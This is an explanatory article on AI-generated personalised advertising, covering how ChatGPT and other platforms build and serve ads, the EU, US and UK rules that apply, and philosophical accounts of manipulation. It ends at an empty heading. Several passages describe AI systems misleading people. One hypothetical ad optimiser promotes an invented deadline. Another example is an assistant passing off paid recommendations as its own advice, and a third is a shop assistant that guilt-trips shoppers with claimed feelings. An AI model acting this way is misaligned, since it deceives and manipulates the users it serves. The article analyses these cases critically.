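# Persuasion and manipulation in AI-generated personalised advertising

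## How AI-written personalised advertising works and who polices it

Generative personalised advertising is advertising whose words, images or conversation an AI system produces for one person or a very small group. It grew out of targeted advertising, in which people make a few versions of an ad and software decides who sees which. Most of it relies on large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text to write and converse, and on similar systems that make pictures and video. ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI, runs on a large language model.

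The main worry about AI-written personalised advertising is manipulation. Advertising has always tried to persuade, but persuasion leaves people able to recognise an influence on their choice, weigh it and reject it, while manipulation works by trickery, concealment, pressure or exploiting a weakness. Advertisers can use close knowledge of a reader for either. An ad system that infers that a woman has newborn twins can show her a double pushchair she had not heard of. It can also time the offer for late at night, when she is too tired to compare prices.

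### From personal data to a finished ad

Producing a personalised ad starts with information about a person. Some of it comes from what people type, click and buy, and some from profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer someone's traits, situation or likely behaviour. Chatbots are a rich new source because people explain their plans and constraints to them in full sentences. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) that ad systems may combine conversations with browsing behaviour and other signals to infer things a person never stated and would not expect them to work out. In *Online ads are becoming harder to spot*, Angus, Hayden and Carah (2026) imagine someone telling an AI assistant about feeling stressed and promptly getting a discount on a case of wine.

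*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that helps interpret what a ChatGPT user wants across several turns of a conversation. The system then runs an auction among advertisers.

A marketer or the advertising platform's software then prepares the prompt, which is the written instructions and material that a model works from. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) list product data, stock levels, prices, website content, sales scripts and guidelines on tone among the raw material for this purpose. A mattress retailer's prompt might include the product page, the current price, the house style and a request for copy aimed at someone furnishing a first flat on a small budget.

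The model then produces variants of the ad, and can write hundreds of headlines in minutes at almost no cost, while a human copywriter might offer a client five. Platforms encourage this. In its guidance on writing ads, OpenAI asks advertisers for "a high volume and diverse set of ads", with a different angle in each. According to the trade publication Digiday, platforms benefit because more variants produce more signals for the auction and, in the end, more revenue.

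ChatGPT chooses which ad to show each person through what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by a score for how well the ad suits the person and the moment, and the ad with the highest result wins. Suppose one advertiser bids $4 per click with a relevance score of 0.5, and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8. The results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins. It pays only what it needed to keep first place, which is 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50 per click. A more relevant ad therefore costs less per click, which gives advertisers a direct financial reason to tailor their ads.

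After an ad is shown, the platform measures the response. Views and clicks are easy to count. To track purchases and sign-ups, the advertiser either installs a pixel, a small piece of code on its website that reports them to the platform, or sends the same information from its own servers. ChatGPT advertisers can ask the system to optimise for these events, called conversions. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, most campaigns on ChatGPT were charged per click or optimised for outcomes.

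The results go back into the system. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) presents data on purchases and sign-ups as a way to match ads to people better and to build optimisation "accountable to real outcomes". If the same system also generates or adapts the ad text, sales figures can influence the wording too, because the system can give more views to variants that sell and copy their features in new ones.

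### How a sales target can produce manipulation

A system designed this way can adopt a manipulative tactic that no one asked for. Suppose the mattress retailer's 200 generated headlines include one that offers a 100-night trial, which is true, and another that warns that "your price" runs out at midnight, which is false. Each headline gets 10,000 views. The first brings 200 sales and the second 260. Software that shifts views towards whatever sells will favour the false deadline, and within days most shoppers may see it. The model can generate this headline without being told to invent a deadline, because similar sales copy is common in the text on which models train. The software then promotes it based on sales, without checking whether it is true.

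The point is easy to put formally. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, c is the situation, and π is the commercial intervention, such as an ad or a change in how an answer describes a product. The first term is the chance that the system recommends the product, or that the user selects it, with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. A sales-driven system searches for the π that makes the user's purchase most likely. But an honest argument and a false deadline can raise the figure by the same amount, and the formula does not distinguish between them. Qiu and Mei therefore treat influence and trustworthiness separately. They add an ethical requirement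 and ask that people be able to find out that an intervention took place, estimate its effect, and discount or undo it.

A personalised advertising system can use a person's weakness, such as loneliness or a shortage of money, without holding any label for it. The system may only detect that a certain kind of message sells well late at night to people with a certain pattern of use, and that pattern may correlate with the weakness. OpenAI bars advertisers from supplying sensitive data, including data on financial distress, but the ban does not remove other signals that correlate with such data.

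The best reply to the argument is that real systems measure more than sales. Platforms review ads, users can report them, and customers return goods that disappoint them. OpenAI describes its auction as an attempt to maximise value for users as well as advertisers. How much these measures protect users depends on what they detect. In March 2026, OpenAI cited low dismissal rates as a good sign (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). A low rate is reasonable evidence that ads do not annoy people, but weaker evidence about deception, since a shopper who believes a false deadline has no reason to hide the ad. A penalty for refunds would work better against false deadlines, at least where buyers later learn the truth.

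The argument that ad systems drift toward manipulation rests mostly on incentives. Qiu and Mei describe the evidence on subtler forms of commercial influence as fragmentary, consisting of demonstrations that a technique is feasible. Incentives alone don't establish how often deployed ad systems become manipulative.

Responsibility for these ads is clearer than the intention behind them, at least in the contract. Under OpenAI's terms, the advertiser is responsible for every generated ad its campaign uses, including ads that the software applies automatically and that the advertiser's staff may never have read. OpenAI does not guarantee that the text will be accurate or lawful.

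### Three places for the ads

The oldest form puts generated text or images into ordinary ad slots, such as those in social media feeds and search results. Meta, Google and TikTok all sell tools for it. Angus and colleagues describe Meta's expanding set of tools, which automatically generate and personalise images, video backgrounds and captions across Facebook and Instagram. TikTok's Symphony suite turns a short prompt or a product link into a promotional video with a script, an artificial presenter and a dubbed voice. In Google's Performance Max campaigns, the advertiser supplies goals, a budget and creative material, and Google's software handles bidding and placement. Readers have had years to learn what these slots are, but Angus and colleagues note that Facebook and Instagram recently replaced the word "sponsored" with a smaller "ad" marker.

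Labelled ads beside a chatbot's answer are newer. Qiu and Mei's survey of company documents describes these ads as of May 2026. ChatGPT placed them below its responses. Microsoft did the same in its assistant Copilot, where the whole conversation in a session could trigger an ad and a short introduction explained the connection. Google ran ads above and below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of search results, and in some markets inside them. Anthropic, by contrast, had committed to keeping its assistant Claude free of ads, and Perplexity showed product listings that advertisers could not pay for. Meta disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI chats but could use those chats to personalise ads elsewhere on its platforms.

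Promotion inside the conversation itself goes furthest, and it can be declared or undeclared. The declared version is a sales assistant. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected US advertisers. Schwartz (2026) explains in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that a user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with an AI agent representing the business, separate from the conversation in which the ad appeared. The user can tell the agent what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the shop. Meta is much further along on its messaging services. The IPA, the trade body for British advertising agencies, reports in *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar* that more than one million businesses use Meta's Business Agents on WhatsApp and Messenger. That figure includes customer service, so it overstates how many businesses use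 the agents to sell.

In the undeclared version, payment changes the assistant's answer. Researchers have designed several ways to sell such influence. In one, advertisers bid to shift the odds of each next token (roughly a word fragment) that the language model writes. Another design auctions each passage of an answer and works the winning product into the text. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that openly auctioned places inside an answer. Payment could also influence an answer less directly, for example when an assistant draws on a sponsored article and omits the word "sponsored" from its summary. The IPA discusses this risk in connection with *TIME* magazine, whose sponsored content Perplexity has reportedly blocked from influencing its models.

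### ChatGPT Ads at the end of 2026

ChatGPT is the clearest example of how fast the second form has spread. OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on 9 February 2026, on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. By 31 August the ad business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Ads reached 31 European countries in the last week of August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

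In *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, OpenAI announced on 21 October that it was expanding ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries, for a total of 89, and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them since the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83 for the same day. But it also gives 63 for September, and adding 26 makes 89, so OpenAI's figure is probably right. The Information put the number of advertisers at 20,000 in late August, but that count may not measure quite the same thing as OpenAI's, which includes any business that has ever run a campaign.

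The data used to choose a ChatGPT ad depends on where the user lives. In the United States, OpenAI can use the current conversation, general location and language. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories and the ads the user has hidden or clicked. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in the autumn, states that personalised ads are "not initially available" in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Users there get ads based on the current conversation and basic context. A week after the European launch, Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before personalised ads began. That would be consistent with the European rules, although Pogorelec names no region. The United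 Kingdom, where ads launched earlier in August, is outside the EEA, and OpenAI's exclusion does not mention it.

The European limit is less strict than it sounds because the system can still use conversations. A single conversation about moving out after a divorce may reveal more than months of browsing.

At first, ChatGPT ads were personalised only in the choice of which ad to show. From 29 October, titles, descriptions, images, language and web links could all change in real time to suit the conversation unless the advertiser opted out, as the Italian trade magazine Engage reported in *ChatGPT Ads, l'AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026). Southern (2026) confirms the default in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. Some advertisers disliked the loss of control, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous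 Ad Enhancements* (2026). In its terms of 10 November, OpenAI reserves the option of "dynamically tailoring" ads to the context of a user's interaction. The automatic changes made the largest chatbot's ads fully generative personalised advertising. This also applies in Europe if the feature runs there, because tailoring to the current conversation needs no stored profile.

### The rules and the bodies that enforce them

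No single authority polices these ads. Consumer law, AI law, platform law and data protection law each cover part of the process, and the industry has its own codes.

The European Union's general law on the subject is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids conduct towards consumers that is misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair and that distorts their decisions. It applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere. Each of the 27 member states has put the directive into its own law, which national authorities and courts apply.

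The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the directive and move its contents into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission argues that the directive predates the data economy and personalisation. The regulation would keep the existing bans and add rules on practices including unfair personalisation, addictive design and dark patterns (interface design that deceives users or obstructs their choices to the trader's benefit). The directive remains the law until the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, both approve the text.

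The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk and bans a few practices, including certain manipulative techniques. The ban on these techniques has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities in the member states enforce it.

The Digital Services Act governs online intermediaries, from web hosts to social networks and search engines, and includes rules on advertising on online platforms. It has applied in full since February 2024. National coordinators enforce it together with the European Commission, which supervises the largest services. It was still uncertain how the Act applied to chatbots when ChatGPT's ads arrived, and Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026) described regulators' approach to such ads as unclear.

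The United States relies on a much older and shorter provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, whatever technology a company uses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, applies it mainly case by case. States also have their own consumer laws.

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom replaced its version of the EU rules with the unfair trading provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which came into force on 6 April 2025. The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority, the main consumer enforcer, decide cases and impose fines itself. Previously, it had to go to court.

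Data protection law covers the personal data used in these ads. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018, and the UK has its own version, alongside separate rules on cookies and similar tracking. The ICO found in November 2026 that language models create no new data protection requirements for advertising, although they may change how companies need to apply the existing ones. A company also remains responsible when an AI agent runs its campaigns. In the United States, state laws provide some of this protection, including Washington's My Health My Data Act, which OpenAI's ad terms mention.

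The advertising industry funds self-regulators to apply an advertising code and rule on complaints. Many national codes follow one published by the International Chamber of Commerce. The UK has the Advertising Standards Authority, and the United States has the National Advertising Division. Their codes are in force but are not statutes, and these bodies cannot fine anyone. They can tell an advertiser to change or withdraw an ad, publish the ruling, and refer unresolved cases to a public authority. Complaints depend on someone noticing a problem, which is harder when an ad is shown only once, to one person. Angus and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep public ad archives that include the variations AI systems make.

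## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A rule against manipulative advertising needs a test for which ads are manipulative, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Joel Rudinow published one of the first philosophical analyses of manipulation in 1978, and most of the literature is much newer. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys this literature, including his own theory. Noggle revised the entry in March 2026.

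Noggle separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is wrong. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb has manipulated her, and few people would object. An ad can likewise meet a definition of manipulation without being morally wrong.

### Five test ads

Five invented ads make it easier to see where the definitions part.

1. The shoe ad. A sports shop's system infers from a man's browsing that he is outgoing, and shows him a labelled ad for a running shoe that talks about Saturday group runs. A more reserved customer sees the same shoe at the same price, with copy about quiet roads at dawn. Every statement in both versions is true.
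2. The loan ad. A woman spends an evening asking a chatbot how to cover her rent, and her messages suggest money trouble. An AI system generates a labelled ad for her that offers a short-term loan, with cash in her account tonight. The lender does pay out that fast, and the ad gives the correct interest rate.
3. The unlabelled recommendation. A man asks an AI assistant which mattress to buy. It recommends one whose maker has paid for the mention, presents the choice as its own advice and shows no label. The facts it gives about the mattress are true.
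4. The labelled sales assistant. The same assistant recommends the same mattress under a label that marks it as sponsored. The operator, meaning the business that deploys the model and gives it standing instructions, has told it to argue for the sponsored product.
5. The pleading assistant. A shopper is about to leave an online shop. The shop's AI assistant says that it will be hurt if she goes without buying anything.

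### Damage to reasoning

People often describe manipulation as bypassing reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that produce behaviour without any deliberation, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. None of the five ads does that, because each person reads some words and then decides. Guilt trips and nagging also leave their targets deliberating, so the literal definition misses most of what people call manipulation. A looser definition that counts every non-rational influence is too broad. It would include graphic pictures of smoking-related disease and dressing up for a job interview, since both work partly on feelings.

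Several philosophers instead identify manipulation by the damage it does to reasoning. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". For Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has, so that she does the wrong thing, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Renzo's manipulator uses the victim's reasoning and does not need to bypass it. This account fits the unlabelled recommendation well, because the man reasons sensibly from the belief that he is getting independent advice, and the mattress maker profits from it. It also fits the pleading assistant, because a shopper who buys something to spare software's feelings is acting on a very bad reason.

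The shoe ad is harder to fault. An outgoing man may enjoy group runs, which gives him a reason to take up running, though not to prefer this shoe to a rival's. How we judge the loan ad depends largely on which reasons matter. The woman has a strong reason to want cash tonight, but she may have a stronger one to avoid expensive debt over the next year. Noggle sees this as the main gap in the approach, since philosophers distinguish many kinds of reasons and nobody has settled which kind manipulators interfere with.

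In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" a person's ability to reflect and weigh the choice. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open because how much thought is enough depends on the decision. Choosing a loan plausibly calls for more thought than choosing a pair of socks. His definition makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal ads at the manipulative end and road signs about deer at the other. One of his borderline cases, a vivid presentation of a particular mortgage's advantages, closely resembles the labelled sales assistant.

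Sunstein also offers a rough test. Manipulated people often justifiably feel betrayed afterwards. The mattress buyer would surely feel betrayed on learning about the payment. The runner might find it creepy that a shop had guessed his personality, but he got the shoe the ad described.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein writes that manipulation is "often (not always)" a kind of trickery, and that no definition captures all of it. He gives two quite different accounts and leaves room for others. He wants a legal right not to be manipulated, but would limit it to egregious cases that do real harm. A legislature could adopt such a right before philosophers agree on the hard cases.

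### Trickery and hidden influence

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong in their own way. A belief goes wrong if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. A manipulator tries to make another person's attitudes go wrong in these ways. Deception is the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs.

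Noggle uses the influencer's own standards, while Jason Hanna prefers objective ones. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's choice with avoiding difficult disputes about autonomy and rationality. But that choice also means that people who are sincere but wrong don't count as manipulators. A lender who believes that quick loans are good for people in trouble does not manipulate the borrower, however badly the loan turns out, just as someone who repeats a falsehood he believes is not lying.

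The unlabelled recommendation is plainly trickery, because the man ends up with a false belief about whose advice he is getting. The pleading assistant suggests that software has feelings and provokes guilt that the situation doesn't warrant. The shoe ad tricks nobody. In the loan ad every belief is true, so the remaining question is whether the ad misdirects attention. If the lender puts "tonight" in large type hoping she won't dwell on the interest rate, the ad is trickery on Noggle's terms.

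Whether the labelled sales assistant is manipulative depends on its arguments. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that models told to promote sponsored books rarely invented facts, but often praised those books and attached caveats to the others. Even a true caveat can be a bad reason disguised as a good one if the assistant would have left it out for a sponsored book.

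Other philosophers put concealment at the centre. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the person is not aware, and could not easily become aware, of it. The influence must also succeed to count as manipulation, so if the target notices it, it is only attempted manipulation.

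On this definition, a labelled ad can still be manipulative, because the label shows that someone paid but not why this person is seeing these words. The runner doesn't know that the shop has guessed his personality, so the tailoring is covert. Whether it is manipulative then depends on whether being outgoing counts as a weakness, which it normally doesn't. Money trouble late at night is more likely to count as one. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three authors, opens with journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". Oddly, the loan ad may be too blunt to count as manipulation, because if it appears directly under the woman's messages about rent, she can easily work out why.

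AI researchers have borrowed heavily from this definition. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adopts it and notes the objections in a footnote. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) keeps the idea that manipulation exploits weaknesses but describes it as only "often" covert. The vocabulary also varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour, and "manipulation" for the part of it that subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. A model found to be "persuasive" in that sense may therefore have used either argument or trickery.

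### Pressure and indifference

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who lets a patient know that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to avoid upsetting her. The doctor does not coerce him, because he could refuse, but she does not persuade him either. Faden and her colleagues call such in-between cases manipulation. The shopper who buys a candle to avoid hurting the pleading assistant is in much the same position.

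Nobody in the other four ads is under this kind of pressure, unless the labelled sales assistant starts to nag. The woman with rent to pay is under a lot of pressure, but it comes from her landlord. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one of several forms of manipulation, so they need not conclude that the unlabelled recommendation isn't manipulative. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, a blog post by the philosopher Michael Klenk, objects that the range of influences between persuasion and coercion is vast and that many of them aren't manipulation, so placing an influence there tells us little about it.

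Klenk's own definition looks at how the manipulator chose the method. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

- he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had shown the target no reasons. The manipulator may still care whether the target has good reasons. Parents, for example, often care whether a small child has good reason to wear a coat, but still choose whatever gets the coat on fastest. Klenk first called this attitude carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* calls it indifference instead, because "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

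This definition can classify two ads with identical wording differently. If a copywriter chose the line about group runs to help an outgoing man see what he might enjoy about running, she did not manipulate him. But the second condition is met if software chose the same line only because it sold more shoes. A system that picks ads on sales alone, like the one that promoted the mattress retailer's false deadline, would meet that condition for all five test ads, even if their wording was honest.

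### Where the definitions disagree

The verdicts look like this:

| | Damage to reasoning | Sunstein | Trickery | Hidden influence | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe ad | No | Mild at most | No | Only if personality is a weakness | No | Yes, if chosen on sales alone |
| Loan ad | Depends which reasons count | Probably | Depends on emphasis | Yes, unless she can easily tell why she sees it | No | Yes, if chosen on sales alone |
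| Unlabelled recommendation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled sales assistant | Depends on its arguments | Borderline | Depends on its arguments | No, if the label is clear | Only if it nags | Yes, if it would argue regardless |
| Pleading assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The unlabelled recommendation and the pleading assistant are both manipulative under nearly every definition. The exceptions are that a definition based on hiding doesn't cover the assistant, because it pleads openly, and one based on pressure doesn't cover the recommendation, because it relies on quiet concealment.

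The simplest repair is to join these accounts with an "or". In 1978, Rudinow proposed that manipulation works by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then narrowed this to count pressure only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist. Under his final version, the pleading assistant manipulates a shopper if the shop expects her to be too lonely or soft-hearted to refuse, and the loan ad is manipulative if the lender is playing on the target's desperation.

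A list like Rudinow's matches everyday usage well but doesn't explain what its items have in common. Noggle argues in his 2025 book that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On his account, trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure produces weakness of will, so that a person does what she judges to be the worse thing, such as paying for a candle she doesn't want. Shlomo Cohen, in a book of the same year, denies that any set of conditions defines manipulation. He describes it as a cluster of features, including getting into someone's head, exploiting vulnerabilities and lack of transparency. Because an influence can have more or fewer of these features, on his view manipulation has no sharp boundary.

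Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that kind of influence is objectionable. This approach suits advertising because hiding a payment, timing an offer for when someone is having a bad night and making a show of hurt feelings are different problems. A label would fix the hidden payment but would not help with the show of hurt feelings.

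A woman's decision to take out an expensive loan after seeing an ad for it is weak evidence that the lender manipulated her. The loan may be her least bad option if the alternative is eviction. Whether the lender manipulated her depends on how it influenced her. Sarah Skwire criticised the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for inferring manipulation from choices they thought irrational, which she saw as contempt for people poorer than themselves.

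### Ordinary emotional advertising

Most advertising appeals to feelings, so a definition of manipulation that condemns every such appeal gives little help in finding the worst ads. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith dismissed advertising in 1958 as the manipulation of consumer desire. Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that ads very seldom manipulate anyone, and Michael Phillips later gathered a large body of evidence that critics overestimate the power of ads.

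This objection applies most strongly to Klenk's definition. He accepts that very many economic interactions will count as manipulative, because sellers rarely aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He replies that manipulation is not bad by definition, so deciding which cases are wrong requires a separate theory. The reply is consistent, but a regulator who adopted the definition would still need another test to tell the shoe ad from the pleading assistant.

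Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. His main example is a scene from the television series *Mad Men*, in which an advertising man sells Kodak a campaign for its new slide projector by calling it a time machine that takes people back to childhood. Sunstein considers the pitch a modest and fairly benign form of manipulation. Klenk objects that many innocent influences engage no deliberation. Sunstein grants in a footnote that some judgements, such as an immediate liking for a food, are properly automatic, and that his definition may not cover attempts to alter them.

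Noggle's standard for emotions works better because it judges emotional ads by whether the feeling suits the facts. Fear suits a warning about lung cancer, and mild pleasure at the thought of running with friends suits an ad for running shoes, but no facts justify guilt about a chatbot's feelings. The standard is less helpful for judging how strong a feeling should be, since nobody can say how much nostalgia is appropriate for a slide projector.

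An advertiser might also defend the shoe ad by arguing that every ad needs some wording, and any wording will appeal to some people more than others, so choosing the wording that suits the reader does no harm. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, have argued along these lines. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but that does not permit a man to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. A better defence of the shoe ad is that its claims are true and the man can easily ignore the line about group runs.

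### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk begins his case against the hidden-influence view with an example from Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend repeating that her parents will be "sick with fear", knowing that this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. His behaviour looks like manipulation even though he hides nothing.

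Klenk also gives an example from advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, Zaire, who works in online marketing, keeps seeing ads for baby products across the internet. She knows exactly why she is being targeted and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk thinks the ads manipulate her. This example is weaker than the guilt trip, because the ads may simply have made her reconsider a question she had never thought much about, and people change their minds that way without anyone wronging them. The ads' persistence seems to be the objectionable part, and that is closer to nagging than to manipulation.

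Klenk also objects to the view that manipulation must be successfully hidden. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride by asking what her colleagues will think when they see her in that car, and she sees through it. On this view he has not manipulated her, so whether he did depends on how alert she was. Klenk finds it strange that the customer's reaction should decide what the salesman did. He thinks the view also shifts blame towards victims who could have noticed, and that it steers policy towards teaching consumers to spot tricks, which is often politically easier than restraining the people who use them.

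Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply that an attempt to hide it is enough. This accounts for the alert customer, although Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum explicitly require the attempt to succeed. It does not account for Janice, whose father made no such attempt. Radim Belohrad argues that the motive is what is concealed, because a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only methods that let the manipulator deny them. But the motive is obvious when a teenager nags for a new phone or a shop's AI assistant begs for a sale.

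The best argument that a pleading AI assistant hides something from shoppers is that it hides the fact that no one is there to be hurt. This works for a shopper who half believes the assistant has feelings, but another shopper may feel guilty even though she knows she is talking to software, and nothing is hidden from her.

Klenk acknowledges that the hidden-influence view has one theoretical advantage, which is that it clearly separates manipulation from coercion. If someone sees an influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to explain what is wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, that seems to be coercion. Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation broadly enough to include coercion, but this implies that an armed robber manipulates his victim, which few people would say. A combined definition can avoid that implication by counting pressure as manipulation only if a reasonable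 person could still resist it.

### When nobody intended it

Most of these definitions require intent, which a language model may not have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots have no communicative intentions, which on the strictest account are intentions to change a listener's mind by getting the listener to recognise that very intention. Part of its argument is that developers tune chatbots with reward models, which score answers by the pooled preferences of many paid raters, not by what the current user thinks. On this view, the assistant does not mean its plea.

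Often the intention is easy to find elsewhere. If the shop's staff wrote the line about being hurt into the assistant's instructions, they intend the guilt, and the model is their tool. If they only told the assistant to stop shoppers leaving and didn't care how, Marcia Baron would still hold them responsible for manipulation. She argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what you want and recklessness about the means. Kate Manne requires even less. In her example, Joan manipulates relatives who neglect her into feeling guilty by giving them extravagant presents, without consciously intending to.

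The difficult case is one in which nobody asked for anything of the kind. Suppose the shop's software tried thousands of parting messages, the one about being hurt kept the most shoppers on the page, and no employee ever read it. Noggle lists five possible responses:

- Manipulation requires no intention at all.
- It does require one, so the software manipulated nobody.
- Machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or exert a "manipulation-like" influence.
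- A system manipulates if the way it influences people shows no concern for how the influence works, as Klenk proposes.
- A system manipulates if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

Noggle expects many people to dislike the first two. Without some limit, the first would imply that a falling branch manipulates someone when it makes him change direction. Klenk provides a limit in the blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* by starting from influence that is not accidental. This covers generative AI without assuming that it has a mind.

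Some AI researchers have redefined intent so that software can have it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition in which a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. An assistant that works out that guilt will keep a shopper on the page would meet this definition, but software that just shows the best-selling message more often probably would not, even when the shopper reads the same words. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one of four components of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. It finds problems in measuring each and concludes that AI systems may learn to manipulate without their designers intending it.

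In advertising, the designer's lack of care is the most promising place to look for manipulation, because it leaves evidence in the objective, the instructions and the checks on the output, which are all on record somewhere. But the advertiser sets the sales target and the platform builds the software meant to meet it, so each can blame the other. A contract that makes the advertiser answerable for every generated ad, as OpenAI's terms do, settles who is responsible between the two companies, but the platform may still be the one that was careless.

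To test whether human designers are manipulating users, Klenk asks whether they would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons to the user. He applies this test to the reminders in Headspace, a meditation app. In his accepted manuscript, he treats "no" as the sign of manipulation, but this must be a slip, since his definition requires "yes". He also suspected that machines might never pass the test, because most could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That worry is now outdated, because current language models can explain why a heavier runner might want more cushioning. Whether they do so in an ad depends on what their operators and developers reward.

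Because the system is software, an auditor could run Klenk's test as an experiment. She could give it two sets of ads, one that helps buyers judge the product and one that only sells it, and see whether it ever shows an ad from the first set when that means losing a sale. Penalising the system for refunds would do little to prevent the assistant's plea, which contains no claim about the product, because a shopper who bought a candle out of guilt may never return it.

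## Advertising that hides what it is

Regulators were already acting against disguised ads in the 1960s, before philosophers had written much about manipulation. Their rules essentially require that an ad's claims not mislead and that people be able to recognise it as an ad. Neither requirement depends on a theory of manipulation, and together they cover most of what Noggle means by deception, including false beliefs about who is speaking.

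### The American test for deception

The test that US regulators use under Section 5 comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress. A deception case needs three elements:

- a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead
- a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and would still be misled
- materiality, which means that the point is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

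The FTC does not have to prove that an ad misled a customer. It does not have to prove intent either, so a false deadline that software generated without instruction is legally as deceptive as one that a copywriter invented.

If an ad has two reasonable readings and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers are not liable for every misreading, though. The FTC's example is a shopper who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would read it. Terminally ill people, for instance, may be more likely than others to believe exaggerated claims about a cure. By the same reasoning, the FTC could judge the loan ad by how a reasonable person who can't pay the rent would read it.

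The FTC generally does not act against obvious exaggeration or opinions about taste or appearance, but it does act against opinions that the speaker does not honestly hold or whose basis the speaker misrepresents. This exception could matter a good deal for AI assistants, which can say "this is the one I would pick" about any product they are instructed to promote.

### Ads in disguise

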